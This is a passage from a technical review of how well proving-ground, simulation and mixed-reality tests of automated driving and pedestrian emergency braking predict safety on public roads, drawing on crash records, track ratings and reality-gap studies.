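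About 30 random interventions were enough to expose most of the broken descriptions. But to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare error at least once, an engineer needs about 3/p interventions, where p is the fraction of cases in which the error appears. An error that occurs once in a thousand cases therefore needs about 3,000. None of the ten systems was a traffic simulator, and the researchers could intervene in all of them at will. Engineers can intervene almost as freely when they compare a simulator with a track, but not when they compare it with a public road.

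### Error bounds for each trial arm

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes an approach that needs fewer real interventions. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a unit, such as a car in a particular conflict, which the researcher runs both with and without the treatment. Each real unit is in only one arm, so the researcher can check the simulator only against the outcomes of that arm.

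Let ε be the largest gap between the simulated and the real cumulative distribution of outcomes in one arm, within any condition. For an outcome that either happens or does not, such as a collision, ε is just the largest difference between the simulated and the real rate. Accuracy in one arm does not guarantee accuracy in the other, so Laudy adds a penalty δ for carrying it across. With outcomes between a and b, the error in the average effect is at most

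$$(b-a)\,(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_0)$$

where 1 and 0 stand for the arms with and without the treatment. An arm that the researcher has checked directly needs no penalty.

Suppose a simulator predicts that automatic emergency braking reduces collisions by 12.5 points on certain roads. Its collision rates for cars without the function are within 2 points of the real ones. Nobody has road data for cars with the function, so the engineer allows for an extra error of up to δ points in their simulated rates, or 2 + δ in total. If δ is 4, the error in the predicted reduction is at most 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 points, and the true reduction is between 4.5 and 20.5 points. If δ could be 8.5 or more, the true reduction could be zero, so the engineer can no longer claim any benefit.

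The conclusion therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. Laudy expects δ to be small when the same simulated mechanism produces both arms and the treatments are similar, as with two settings of one braking function. But for the simulator that replays recorded traffic, δ is 64 points even though ε is zero. When the front car always brakes, 26% of followers brake in the replay, compared with 90% on the road.

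Laudy proposes several checks, one of which is to give both arms the same treatment and see whether the simulator is equally accurate in both. Another is to compare errors within subgroups, because errors in different subgroups can cancel out. For example, if a simulator's collision rates are 7 percentage points too high in daylight and 3 points too low in the dark, its overall rate will be exactly right on roads where 30% of conflicts occur in daylight. The most direct check is to compare the simulated effect with that of a real randomised trial, so the framework reduces the need for trials but does not remove it.

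The bound is correct for averages, but Laudy also states it for medians and other quantiles, where it fails. Suppose 51% of real stopping distances are 10 metres and 49% are 30 metres, and the simulator reverses these shares. Then ε is only 0.02 and the bound on the error is 0.4 metres per arm, but the real median is 10 metres and the simulated median is 30. Engineers who care about the longest stopping distances should not rely on ε.

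Causal abstraction suits comparing a simulator with a track, because engineers can carry out a list of interventions in both. Laudy's bound covers one treatment and one outcome, and it can use road data from the arm that already exists. Its weakness is that δ remains an assumption until somebody observes the other arm.

### What an engineer must document

To claim that a result from a track or a simulator holds on particular roads, an engineer has to document:

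- the exact treatment and outcome, and the roads, vehicles and period that the claim covers
- the selection diagram, with a reason for every variable that has no selection node
- the results within each condition, with the number of runs
- how common each condition is among conflicts on the target roads, and the source of that figure
- the conditions that occur on the roads but not in the trial, and their share of conflicts
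- any known error in each arm and condition, the assumed penalty δ, and the value of δ at which the conclusion would change

The last item applies to tracks as well as simulators. Suppose the collision rates measured on the track could be off by up to 2 points per arm in daylight and 5 in the dark. Errors in the two arms can add together, so the reduction of 12.5 points on the roads could be off by up to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 points, before allowing for chance.

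Even complete documentation supports transferring only one result. With interventional equivalence, the engineer could also learn what happens if the car brakes earlier, swerves instead, or meets two hazards at once. Under the weaker conditions, each of these questions needs its own diagram, because a difference between the test setting and the road that is harmless for one question may invalidate the answer to another. For example, faded lane markings may not matter for emergency braking, but they do for lane keeping.

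The weaker conditions still require the engineer to assume that the track and the road work alike wherever the diagram has no selection node, and track data alone cannot confirm this. For emergency braking, the assumption that most needs outside evidence is that a car responds to a dummy as it would to a person.

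## What proving grounds reproduce and what they leave out

A track test assumes, among other things, that a car responds to a dummy as it would to a person. On a proving ground, the tyres, brakes and sensors are real, but the pedestrians are dummies, the other vehicles are robots or have briefed drivers, and the test team decides which situations occur.

### A track test, link by link

In a typical pedestrian test, a car approaches at a set speed, a dummy crosses its path, and the testers record how much the car slows before it reaches the dummy. This procedure leaves some arrows of the causal graph as they are on a public road, removes others, and holds some variables constant.

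| Link in traffic | On the track |
|---|---|
| Friction → stopping distance | Kept, but friction has one value |
| Pedestrian's appearance → detection | Kept, but the dummy has one appearance |
| Weather and time of day → friction and light | Cut, because the testers choose both |
| Human driver's attention → braking | Cut in tests of emergency braking, because the driver does not brake |
| Car's caution → number of conflicts | Cut, because the testers stage the conflict |
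| Car's behaviour → other road users' behaviour | Cut once a robot follows its set path |

Proving grounds remove confounding by weather and time of day, as random assignment would, but a test that holds a variable at one value can't show what happens at others. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems Using Current ADAS*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, lists typical surface requirements, including a flat, smooth road with a coefficient of friction above 0.9. In the earlier example, where a car has 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h, the brake threat number on that surface is at most 0.36. It passes 1 only when friction falls below about 0.33, so runs on the standard surface don't show how the car would perform on slippery roads.

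Track tests that always dress the pedestrian dummy the same way can miss failures that occur with other clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Its paper *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three cars at 40 km/h with different clothing and street lighting. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, while a Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

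The effect of clothing also depended on the lighting. On low beams, the Honda did not slow for black or white clothing on an unlit road. With 10 lux of street lighting, it slowed by 9% for black clothing and 95% for white, and with 20 lux it slowed by 39% and 62%. A test with one outfit at one light level covers only one of these six combinations. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) also found widely varying results at night, from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

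Staging a conflict leaves out how the vehicle's earlier driving affects whether the conflict arises. This matters more for an ADS than for emergency braking, because an ADS chooses its own speed. Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo put the company's system through European and American track tests. In the test where a child dummy steps out from behind parked cars, the system had already detected the dummy and slowed down. It also slowed for the parked cars and a nearby intersection. To produce the intended emergency, the testers added vehicles to block the system's view, covered the road signs and deleted the intersection from its map.

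The system avoided every collision, including in one set of runs where a car cut in 3 metres ahead instead of 7.5. This is evidence that the system can handle the staged emergencies, but the evidence comes from the manufacturer, and the altered map made the tested system slightly different from the one on the road. The tests could not measure how many emergencies the system prevents by driving cautiously.

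Tests that stage conflicts can rank two cars in the wrong order because they leave out how often each car gets into conflicts. Suppose car A gets into 10 conflicts with pedestrians per million miles and hits the pedestrian in 10% of them. Car B is more cautious and gets into only 2, but hits the pedestrian in 30% of them. On the road, A has 1.0 collisions per million miles and B has 0.6, but in staged conflicts B would hit the pedestrian three times as often as A.

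### The Michigan assessment

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan, which runs the Mcity test track, propose a two-part assessment. The Driver Licensing Test measures how a car handles staged conflicts, and the Driving Intelligence Test measures how often it crashes over whole trips.

The licensing test has 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. The group graded the difficulty of each case against human driving. For cut-ins, it extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the following car had to brake. A high-risk case requires harder braking than 99% of the human drivers used, and the test omits cases beyond the observed range. The car drives each case three times and fails the scenario if it collides even once.

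The group tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, where it passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It then drove about 3,500 laps among simulated vehicles for the Driving Intelligence Test. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Waiting for such rare events would take too long, so the simulator makes other vehicles behave dangerously more often and then corrects for this:

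$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here C is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that run's traffic in ordinary driving, and q is its probability in the test. Suppose a driver runs a red light at one crossing in 100,000, and the simulator raises this to one in 10. Each crash in these encounters counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If the tested car crashes in 30% of them, 1,000 simulated crossings produce about 30 crashes and an estimate of 3 per million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need about 333,000 crossings to produce one crash. The estimate is accurate only if p is. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate is twice the estimate.

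Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also counts impacts below 5 mph, many of which probably never reach official records, but this could hardly explain a thousandfold difference. The software received the exact positions of other road users instead of detecting them, so it might well do worse with real sensors.

The physical tests at Mcity were much smaller. In five cases, a dummy car on a robotic platform turned left across the path of a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, and in five others a dummy child crossed the road. The Tesla used its own sensors and avoided all ten collisions. Even if the ten cases were equally difficult, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Autoware had crashed in 56% and 79% of simulated runs in the same two scenarios, but the Tesla runs different software,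 so the comparison does not show whether the simulation matches the track.

The group also installed Autoware in a Lincoln, which drove on the empty track among virtual vehicles. It crashed in various ways, as it had in the simulation, but the group doesn't report a crash rate for the track. As in the simulation, Autoware received the positions of the virtual vehicles directly, so neither setting tested its perception.

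In October 2026 the group published a fuller account in two papers (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* sets out the method formally and renames the licensing test the Behavioral Competency Test. *Part II* reports the results. The main figures are unchanged from the 2025 paper, although that paper gave the number of scenarios passed as six in one place and eight in another.

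The second paper adds collision rates for each scenario, a detail that a pass or fail result leaves out. Autoware failed both the unprotected left turn, with collisions in 2.6% of runs, and the scenario of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, with collisions in 79%. The paper also grades how cautiously the car drove. Autoware passed the crosswalk scenario without a collision, but in 6 of 150 runs it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it. In 93% of runs it waited for several seconds, which is safe but could hold up traffic.

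### Choosing the situations to test

According to the 2026 paper, the Michigan scenarios represent crash types that make up 63.3% of crashes in the surrounding county, lower than the 71.5% reported in 2025. Researchers have tried to find a better basis for choosing test situations, starting with the tracks.

In *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?*, Chen, Arief and colleagues (2019) made what they call the first systematic attempt to score proving grounds. They took 2,476 short encounters between two vehicles from traffic recorded in Ann Arbor and used an algorithm to find where on each track's road map the vehicles' paths fitted best.

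| Track | Area | Scenario coverage, relative to Mcity | Coverage per unit of land, relative to Mcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity, Michigan | 32 acres | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Almono, Uber's track in Pittsburgh | 42 acres | 0.986 | 0.75 |
| Kcity, South Korea | 88 acres | 0.994 | 0.36 |

The coverage scores are nearly equal, so the last column mostly reflects the size of the tracks. The scores are relative to Mcity's, so its 1.00 doesn't mean that every encounter fitted. The encounters came from Mcity's home city, which may have favoured it. More importantly, the method is based only on the shape of the roads. A track can have room for an encounter and still lack the rain, darkness or reacting drivers that made it dangerous.

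In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), a team from Virginia Tech and Dalian University of Technology, present a method for choosing which recorded situations a test should contain. They used data from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. After filtering, they had 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes, from which their method selected 118 test cases.

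The method aims for coverage, meaning that the selected cases include rare and dangerous situations, because a sample chosen only to be representative would consist almost entirely of uneventful driving. It also aims for representativeness, so the cases are weighted to match the mix in the whole pool and avoid exaggerating the danger. The team combines the weights with the ADS's passes and failures to calculate a score called Scaling Risk. A score of 2.5 means that the ADS has two and a half times the crash risk of human drivers.

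Companies choose safe areas for their first deployments, which makes a fair comparison with human drivers difficult, as Feng Guo, one of the researchers, describes in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*. The weights are meant to correct for this. But the cases match traffic only on the 48 features the team measured, which describe the car's motion and the position and speed of the nearest vehicle. These features don't include light, weather or pedestrians' clothing, so a set of cases can match ordinary traffic on all 48 and still have too many or too few cases in the dark. The team also left out single-vehicle conflicts, partly because the radar had no other vehicle to measure.

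### Emergency braking ratings and crash records

Pedestrian emergency braking provides the best available check on whether track results carry over to the road, because researchers have both track ratings and crash records for it. IIHS began rating these systems in 2019, in daylight only. Three years later it published a study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes, which it summarises in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. About 650 crashes had detailed records:

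| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% |
| Night, without street lighting | None |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

This was not a randomised trial, so the results may partly reflect more careful driving by buyers who pay for the system. The study adjusted for drivers' age and sex and for headlight quality. According to the abstract of *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, it also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect, which partly corrects for differences between drivers. The study had only 650 crashes spread over several conditions, so "none" means that it detected no reduction, and some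 effect is still possible.

Unlit roads also tend to be fast roads, so the crash records don't show whether the systems fail because of darkness or speed. Track tests can separate the two. In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 IIHS track runs with 212 vehicles. They estimated the closing speed at which the average brake threat number reaches 1, meaning that braking alone can no longer avoid the dummy. This speed was 67 km/h in daylight or with high beams, but only 49 km/h at night with low beams. At 55 km/h, the average system could therefore stop for the dummy by day but not at night with low beams, and at 80 km/h it could not stop in any of these conditions. Both darkness and speed matter, which is consistent with the crash records.

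IIHS introduced a night test in August 2022. The track has less than 1 lux of light, about that of a full moon. An adult dummy either crosses the road or represents someone walking along its edge. The car makes five runs at each speed, up to 60 km/h, with high and low beams tested separately. IIHS adjusts the score for cars that switch to high beams automatically, because their drivers are more likely to have high beams on.

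IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that 19 of the first 23 vehicles tested had one of the two highest ratings in daylight, but eight of those 19 received the lowest rating or no credit at night. A high daylight rating was therefore a poor guide to performance in the dark. IIHS found this weakness on a track once it tested in the dark, so the daylight tests had missed it because of the conditions chosen, not because they were run on a track.

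IIHS petitioned the American government to require systems that work in the dark, noting that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads (*Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark*, 2022). In 2023 it made a good night rating a condition of its highest award, and it has since given night performance more weight in its ratings. AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising* reports that systems' effectiveness at night on the track rose from 0% to 60%. But manufacturers can improve a car's response to the standard dummy without improving its response to pedestrians who look different from it; the Honda that did not respond to reflective strips had the second-highest night rating.

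A larger study of crash records found a smaller benefit. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the American government, linked vehicle equipment to police reports from 16 states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that pedestrian emergency braking reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). Braking for other cars reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%.

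The 8.5% is far below the 30% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found. PARTS included crashes with cyclists, covered different vehicles and corrected for newer models, but it is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain. Neither study had data on whether drivers had switched the system off.

PARTS also found no significant difference in effectiveness between light and dark. This is weak evidence against the IIHS result, because PARTS used a strict criterion to avoid false positives. By a rough calculation, if half the crashes had happened in the light and half in the dark, the two reductions would have had to differ by about 15 percentage points to meet that criterion, so PARTS could have missed a benefit of 15% in the light and none in the dark.

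Track tests identified conditions in which the systems fail, but they are a poor guide to how many crashes the systems prevent. At speeds up to 40 km/h, the average system could stop for the dummy in every lighting condition tested. Yet on roads with a 40 km/h limit, IIHS found only 32% fewer pedestrian crashes. This may be partly because real pedestrians step out later than the dummy, wear other clothes or cross in front of turning cars. Attentive drivers also avoid many of the easier conflicts without help, so the conflicts that lead to crashes tend to be harder ones.

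### Using track results with exposure data

A track trial can prove that a fault exists without any data from public roads. The Honda's runs with reflective strips show that the fault needs fixing, however few pedestrians wear such strips. A trial can also compare two software versions in the same staged conflict, especially if the testers randomise the order of the runs. Repeated successes put an upper limit on the failure rate in that conflict, which is probably below 3% after 100 runs without a collision. None of these results gives a crash rate for public roads, because the testers decided how often each conflict occurred.

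Exposure data show how often each condition occurs among conflicts on the road, and the transport formula uses these frequencies as weights. Suppose 60% of pedestrian conflicts on certain roads occur in daylight, nine-tenths of them at closing speeds below 67 km/h, and 40% occur at night with low beams, half of them below 49 km/h. If the average system stops in time only below those speeds, it avoids a collision in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of conflicts. Engineers can use the same data to compare remedies. If three-quarters of the night conflicts are below 67 km/h, automatic high beams would raise the share of collisions avoided to 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 84%.

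These percentages hold only for conflicts like the staged one, with an upright adult in plain view on a dry, straight road. If only 40% of road conflicts are like that, the track results support avoidance in about 30% of all conflicts (0.4 × 74%) and give no information about the other 60%.

For an ADS, the weights depend on how the vehicle drives. Records of human driving show which conflicts people get into, but a system that slows down beside parked cars will encounter fewer children at close range and perhaps more impatient drivers behind it. Its developer therefore needs exposure data from the system's own driving on public roads, or a simulation in which other road users react to it.

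## What simulators and mixed-reality tests reproduce

In a simulator, other road users can react to an ADS, and nobody gets hurt if it hits them. Engineers can therefore run randomised trials that would be unethical in traffic, with as many runs as they need. The results may not transfer to real roads, however, because they all depend on models of sensors, vehicles and people.

### Randomised trials in simulation

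BMW compares an automated driving function with human drivers in simulated traffic, as Wang, Fahrenkrog and colleagues describe in *Prospective safety assessment of highly automated driving functions using stochastic traffic simulation*. In each run, a computer draws the traffic and the drivers' characteristics at random from distributions. Either the function or a model of a human driver then controls the vehicle under study, and the computer records whether it crashes.

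The computer can draw a new situation for every run, or simulate each situation twice, once with the function and once without. The second method is usually more precise. Suppose the human model crashes in 10% of situations and the function in 6%. With 1,000 different situations for each, the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 1.2 points. If both face the same 1,000 situations, and the function crashes only where the human model also crashes, the standard error is 0.6 points. The second method then needs about a quarter as many runs for the same precision.

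Paired runs also identify the particular crashes that the function would have prevented, which no road trial can do. But these results are reliable only if the simulator is counterfactually equivalent to real traffic, which is a stricter condition than estimating the average effect requires.

In one simulated BMW trial, three vehicles approach an obstacle in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. Over 40,000 runs, the probability of staying crash-free was 58.2% with the function and 29.9% with the human model, a difference of 28.3 points. If half the runs were in each group, the margin of error from chance on that difference is about 1 point either way. To collect comparable evidence on a real motorway, experimenters would have to put an obstacle in front of drivers thousands of times.

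The result depends heavily on how the team modelled the two kinds of driver:

- The human model perceives only what it looks at, has variable reaction times, and must choose under time pressure among nine options, such as braking, swerving left or doing both.
- The function perceives everything visible at once, measures speed differences accurately, picks the manoeuvre most likely to be safe, and reacts faster on average.

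These assumptions made some benefit almost certain, and the trial estimated its size. Suppose a real sensor missed the obstacle in 10% of encounters and the car crashed each time. The crash-free share with the function would fall to 52.4% and the benefit to 22.5 points. The trial would then have overstated the benefit by 5.8 points, about six times the margin of error from chance, and extra runs would not reduce that error.

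Wang and colleagues write that a longer range of view helps both kinds of driver, but in their table the function's crash-free share is lower with 250 metres of visibility (56.5%) than with 125 metres (59.9%). If the runs were evenly divided, this difference is too large to be chance. It could come from the way vehicles interact, a modelling flaw or a misprint, and rerunning the same simulation would not settle which.

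A second trial, of 8,000 runs, simulated a car approaching the end of a traffic jam. The function reduced the car's accidents by 28% to 49%, depending on the jam's speed and how much the traffic varied. Other drivers caused many of the accidents, for example by hitting the car from behind, so this estimate also depends on how the simulation models other drivers. *Assessment of traffic safety interventions using virtual randomized controlled trials* (2022) applies virtual trials to collisions at urban intersections, including those involving vehicles that exchange data by radio.

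Wang and colleagues call validity the central requirement of the method. They suggest that recognised test institutes physically repeat a sample of the simulated runs.

### What researchers measure about the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the matching real situation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of this gap. Of these, 76% propose a way to reduce it, and 94% report some kind of validation or measurement.

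Most of the measurements relate to safety only indirectly. The mapping groups the main measures into four families: sensor data, ADS behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. In total, 107 studies compared sensor data or what the software detected in them, and 96 compared how the ADS drove, for instance its speed or path. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 use measures from at least two families, and three use all four.

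Even a study that uses all four may not establish whether a discrepancy matters. To establish that, researchers must show that the discrepancy changes how the ADS drives and that this change alters the test's verdict. The mapping did not record how many studies do this.

The same discrepancy between a simulated car and a real one can change the result of one test but not another. Suppose the simulated brakes respond a tenth of a second sooner than the real ones. At 50 km/h, the real car then needs another 1.4 metres to stop. If the simulated car stops 5 metres short of a pedestrian, the real car also stops in time, but if the simulated car stops only 1 metre short, the real car hits the pedestrian.

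A simulator test can be wrong in two ways. It creates false confidence when the ADS passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the ADS fails only in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for collections of paired tests, with the two errors counted separately. Fremont and colleagues had already used the basic design in 2020, when they specified scenarios in simulation and then repeated matching ones with a real vehicle.

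### One small car, four kinds of test

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulation with reality in steps. They ran a small model car, fitted with a camera and a depth sensor, on indoor tracks a few metres across. In a mixed-reality test, a physical vehicle responds to both real and simulated objects.

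| Test | The car and its movement | What the sensors report |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Each row differs from the one above it in only one column, so the team could tell whether a change in the result came from the car's movement or from its sensor data.

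They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed. They had trained it on 50 laps of real driving in the first room. The other was a modular system that detects obstacles with the depth sensor and plans a path around them. The first room had an easy course, with obstacles on the straights, and a hard one, with obstacles in or just after a bend. The second room had a different track and an unfamiliar background. A run failed if the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

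| System and course | Real world | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

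The totals are similar, with 7 failures in 29 real runs and 5 in 29 software-only runs, but the failures occurred in different conditions. All the simulated failures came from the network on the hard course, where the real car never failed, while all the real failures came from combinations in which the simulated car never failed. An engineer relying on the simulator would have tried to fix a problem the real car did not have and overlooked two that it did. The mixed-reality tests had the same number of failures as the real ones in every row.

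The simulated car's movement was also inaccurate. Given the same commands as the real car, it travelled 30% too far and turned left with a radius 45% too small. Using a real car removed almost all of this error, except in braking distance, which was 5 cm too long, out of 18 cm, compared with 2 cm too short in the simulator. Yet with the real car and simulated images, the network still drove off the track in every run on the hard course. It stopped failing only when the team also replaced the simulated images with real ones.

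For the modular system, the team bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions. The real car completed the hard course in all eight runs. The distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres, even though the simulated car still did not move exactly like the real one. The real failures had therefore come from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

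This is good evidence that perception mattered more than movement for these two systems, but the result may not hold for others. The network was trained on real images, so the simulated ones were unfamiliar to it. On a common image-similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images scored 0.21 against the real ones and the mixed images scored 0.93. A network trained on simulated images might do better in simulation than in reality. The car also moved at well under 1 m/s, and errors in simulating tyres probably matter more for a sliding full-size car.

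The equal failure counts also do not prove equal rates, because with 4 failures in 8 runs the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The 29 runs repeat three courses and are not a sample of driving situations. Some of the agreement was to be expected, because only the obstacles were simulated. Those obstacles did not move, so the experiment could not test whether simulated people react as real people do.

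### Mixed reality on a proving ground

Koopmann and colleagues suggest that combining a physical prototype with simulation could be a step towards proving-ground trials whose results transfer. On a test track, a real car running a randomly assigned software version could brake for a simulated child. The tyres, brakes and most of the sensor data would be real, and nobody would be in the car's path. Unlike a dummy, the simulated child could wear different clothes in each run or hesitate when the car approached.

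But the simulated object has to appear in the right place. In the small-car experiment, the team measured how well the outlines of real and simulated obstacles overlapped in the camera image, where 1 is a perfect match. A single obstacle scored 0.90 at 1.2 metres and 0.68 at 1.6 metres, and a pair scored 0.29 at 1.6 metres.

This is harder at higher speeds. During a delay of 50 milliseconds, which is one camera frame on the model car, a car travels 3 cm at 0.6 m/s but 70 cm at 50 km/h. The team located its car with a motion-capture system accurate to less than a millimetre, and a full-size test would need another way to track the vehicle quickly and precisely.

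Mixed reality also helps only with the parts that are real. The Michigan tests with virtual traffic, for example, used a real car on a real track but bypassed the car's perception. The reactions of other road users are the hardest part to make real. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Zofka and colleagues put a real pedestrian in a mixed-reality testbed. A real pedestrian could react in ways that a simulated one does not.

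### A stunt manoeuvre in simulation and on a car park

A simulation can also match reality more closely on some measurements than on others within a single manoeuvre. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives on in the same direction of travel. The manoeuvre might one day help a car avoid a collision that braking cannot prevent.

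A learned controller succeeded in 90% of attempts under the conditions in which it was developed. The team then ran 1,152 simulated attempts, varying the weather, the start of the manoeuvre and the controller's switching points. Only 16.9% met the team's criteria, which required the car to turn by 170 to 190 degrees and stop spinning and sliding by the end.

The simulator may have caused some of this drop. No attempt succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the software placed the car in the scene, probably because the suspension was still settling. Without those attempts, the success rate is 22.6%. The success rate was also lower in fog (4.9%) than in clear weather (about 20%), but in the fog runs the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre started, so the simulator set-up confounded the effect of fog with that of rolling.

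For comparison, the team's Mini Cooper performed two J-turns in a car park. The last column gives the average over the successful simulated attempts.

| Measurement | First real run | Second real run | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of rotation | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
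| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the manoeuvre transfers, and so does the rate of rotation after adjusting for speed, but forces and roll do not. The evidence on geometry is weak. The simulated average includes only attempts that ended within 10 degrees of a half turn, so the agreement in heading shows little more than that both real attempts succeeded. A controller with a true success rate of only 22% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

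The conditions were also only loosely matched. The real car reached 5.6 m/s, while the simulated car reached 12.8 m/s and a peak rotation rate of 208°/s in the controller's development runs. Dividing peak rotation rate by peak speed, as a rough correction for speed, gives about 7 and 23 degrees per metre for the two real runs and 16 for the simulated ones. The real runs differ from each other by more than either differs from the simulation, so more runs are needed to tell whether this measurement transfers.

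The mismatch in roll is more convincing, even with only two runs. A car that accelerates harder sideways should lean more, but the simulated car had only about a tenth of the real car's roll despite 3.5 to 11 times its sideways acceleration. The simulated car's higher speed cannot explain that. The team suspects that the simulated suspension is too stiff. The simulator might therefore be adequate for predicting whether the car turns round, but not whether it rolls over.

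### Comparing adjustment sets inside a simulator

Staging dangerous manoeuvres with real vehicles is expensive and risky, so it helps to find a simulator's faults without doing so. Koopmann and colleagues propose a check that needs only simulated data and a causal graph. It tests whether different ways of correcting for confounding give the same effect, as they should. Each way uses an adjustment set, a set of variables that removes confounding when an analyst holds them constant. The analyst estimates the effect separately for each combination of the variables' values, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how common the combination is.

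In the earlier example, rain makes roads slippery and also slows traffic. The analyst can remove this confounding by comparing situations with the same weather or the same speed, so rain and speed are each an adjustment set.

Suppose it rains in half of the simulated situations. Friction is low in 90% of the rainy situations and 10% of the dry ones, and traffic is slow in 80% of the rainy situations and 20% of the dry ones. The rates of critical braking are:

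| | Low friction | Normal friction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast traffic | 40% | 20% |
| Slow traffic | 20% | 10% |

Half of all situations involve slow traffic, so adjusting for speed gives 30% for low friction and 15% for normal friction, an effect of 15 percentage points. Adjusting for rain gives the same effect, since (24% + 36%)/2 = 30% and (12% + 18%)/2 = 15%.

Suppose the simulator also blurs the camera image in rain, which adds 10 points to the rate of critical braking in every rainy situation. The graph has no arrow for this effect. Adjusting for rain still gives an estimated friction effect of 15 points, but adjusting for speed gives 21.7. At any given speed, low-friction situations are more often rainy than normal-friction ones, so part of the blur's effect is counted as an effect of friction.

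The simulator and the graph do not match, but the disagreement does not establish which is wrong. In this example the graph is probably wrong, because rain also blurs cameras on real roads. Koopmann and colleagues leave open whether causal theory can help find the cause of such a disagreement.

A simulator can pass the check and still be a poor guide to real traffic. If low friction adds 30 points on the road but 15 in the simulator, both adjustment sets give 15, so the simulator passes. A simulator without cyclists can also pass if the graph omits them too, because the check can't detect road users missing from both.

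Engineers can strengthen the check by setting the factor directly in the simulator and comparing the result with the adjusted estimates. This would reveal the flaw in the simulator that replays recorded traffic. In its data, followers appear to react to the front car's braking, but when engineers change that braking, the followers do not respond. This check still compares the simulator only with itself, so it cannot replace real measurements.

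### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

An imperfect simulator can still make real tests more informative. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as control variates. The engineer tests a random sample of situations both physically and in simulation, and simulates many more. The estimate of the real average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \beta\,(\bar{S} - \mu_S)$$

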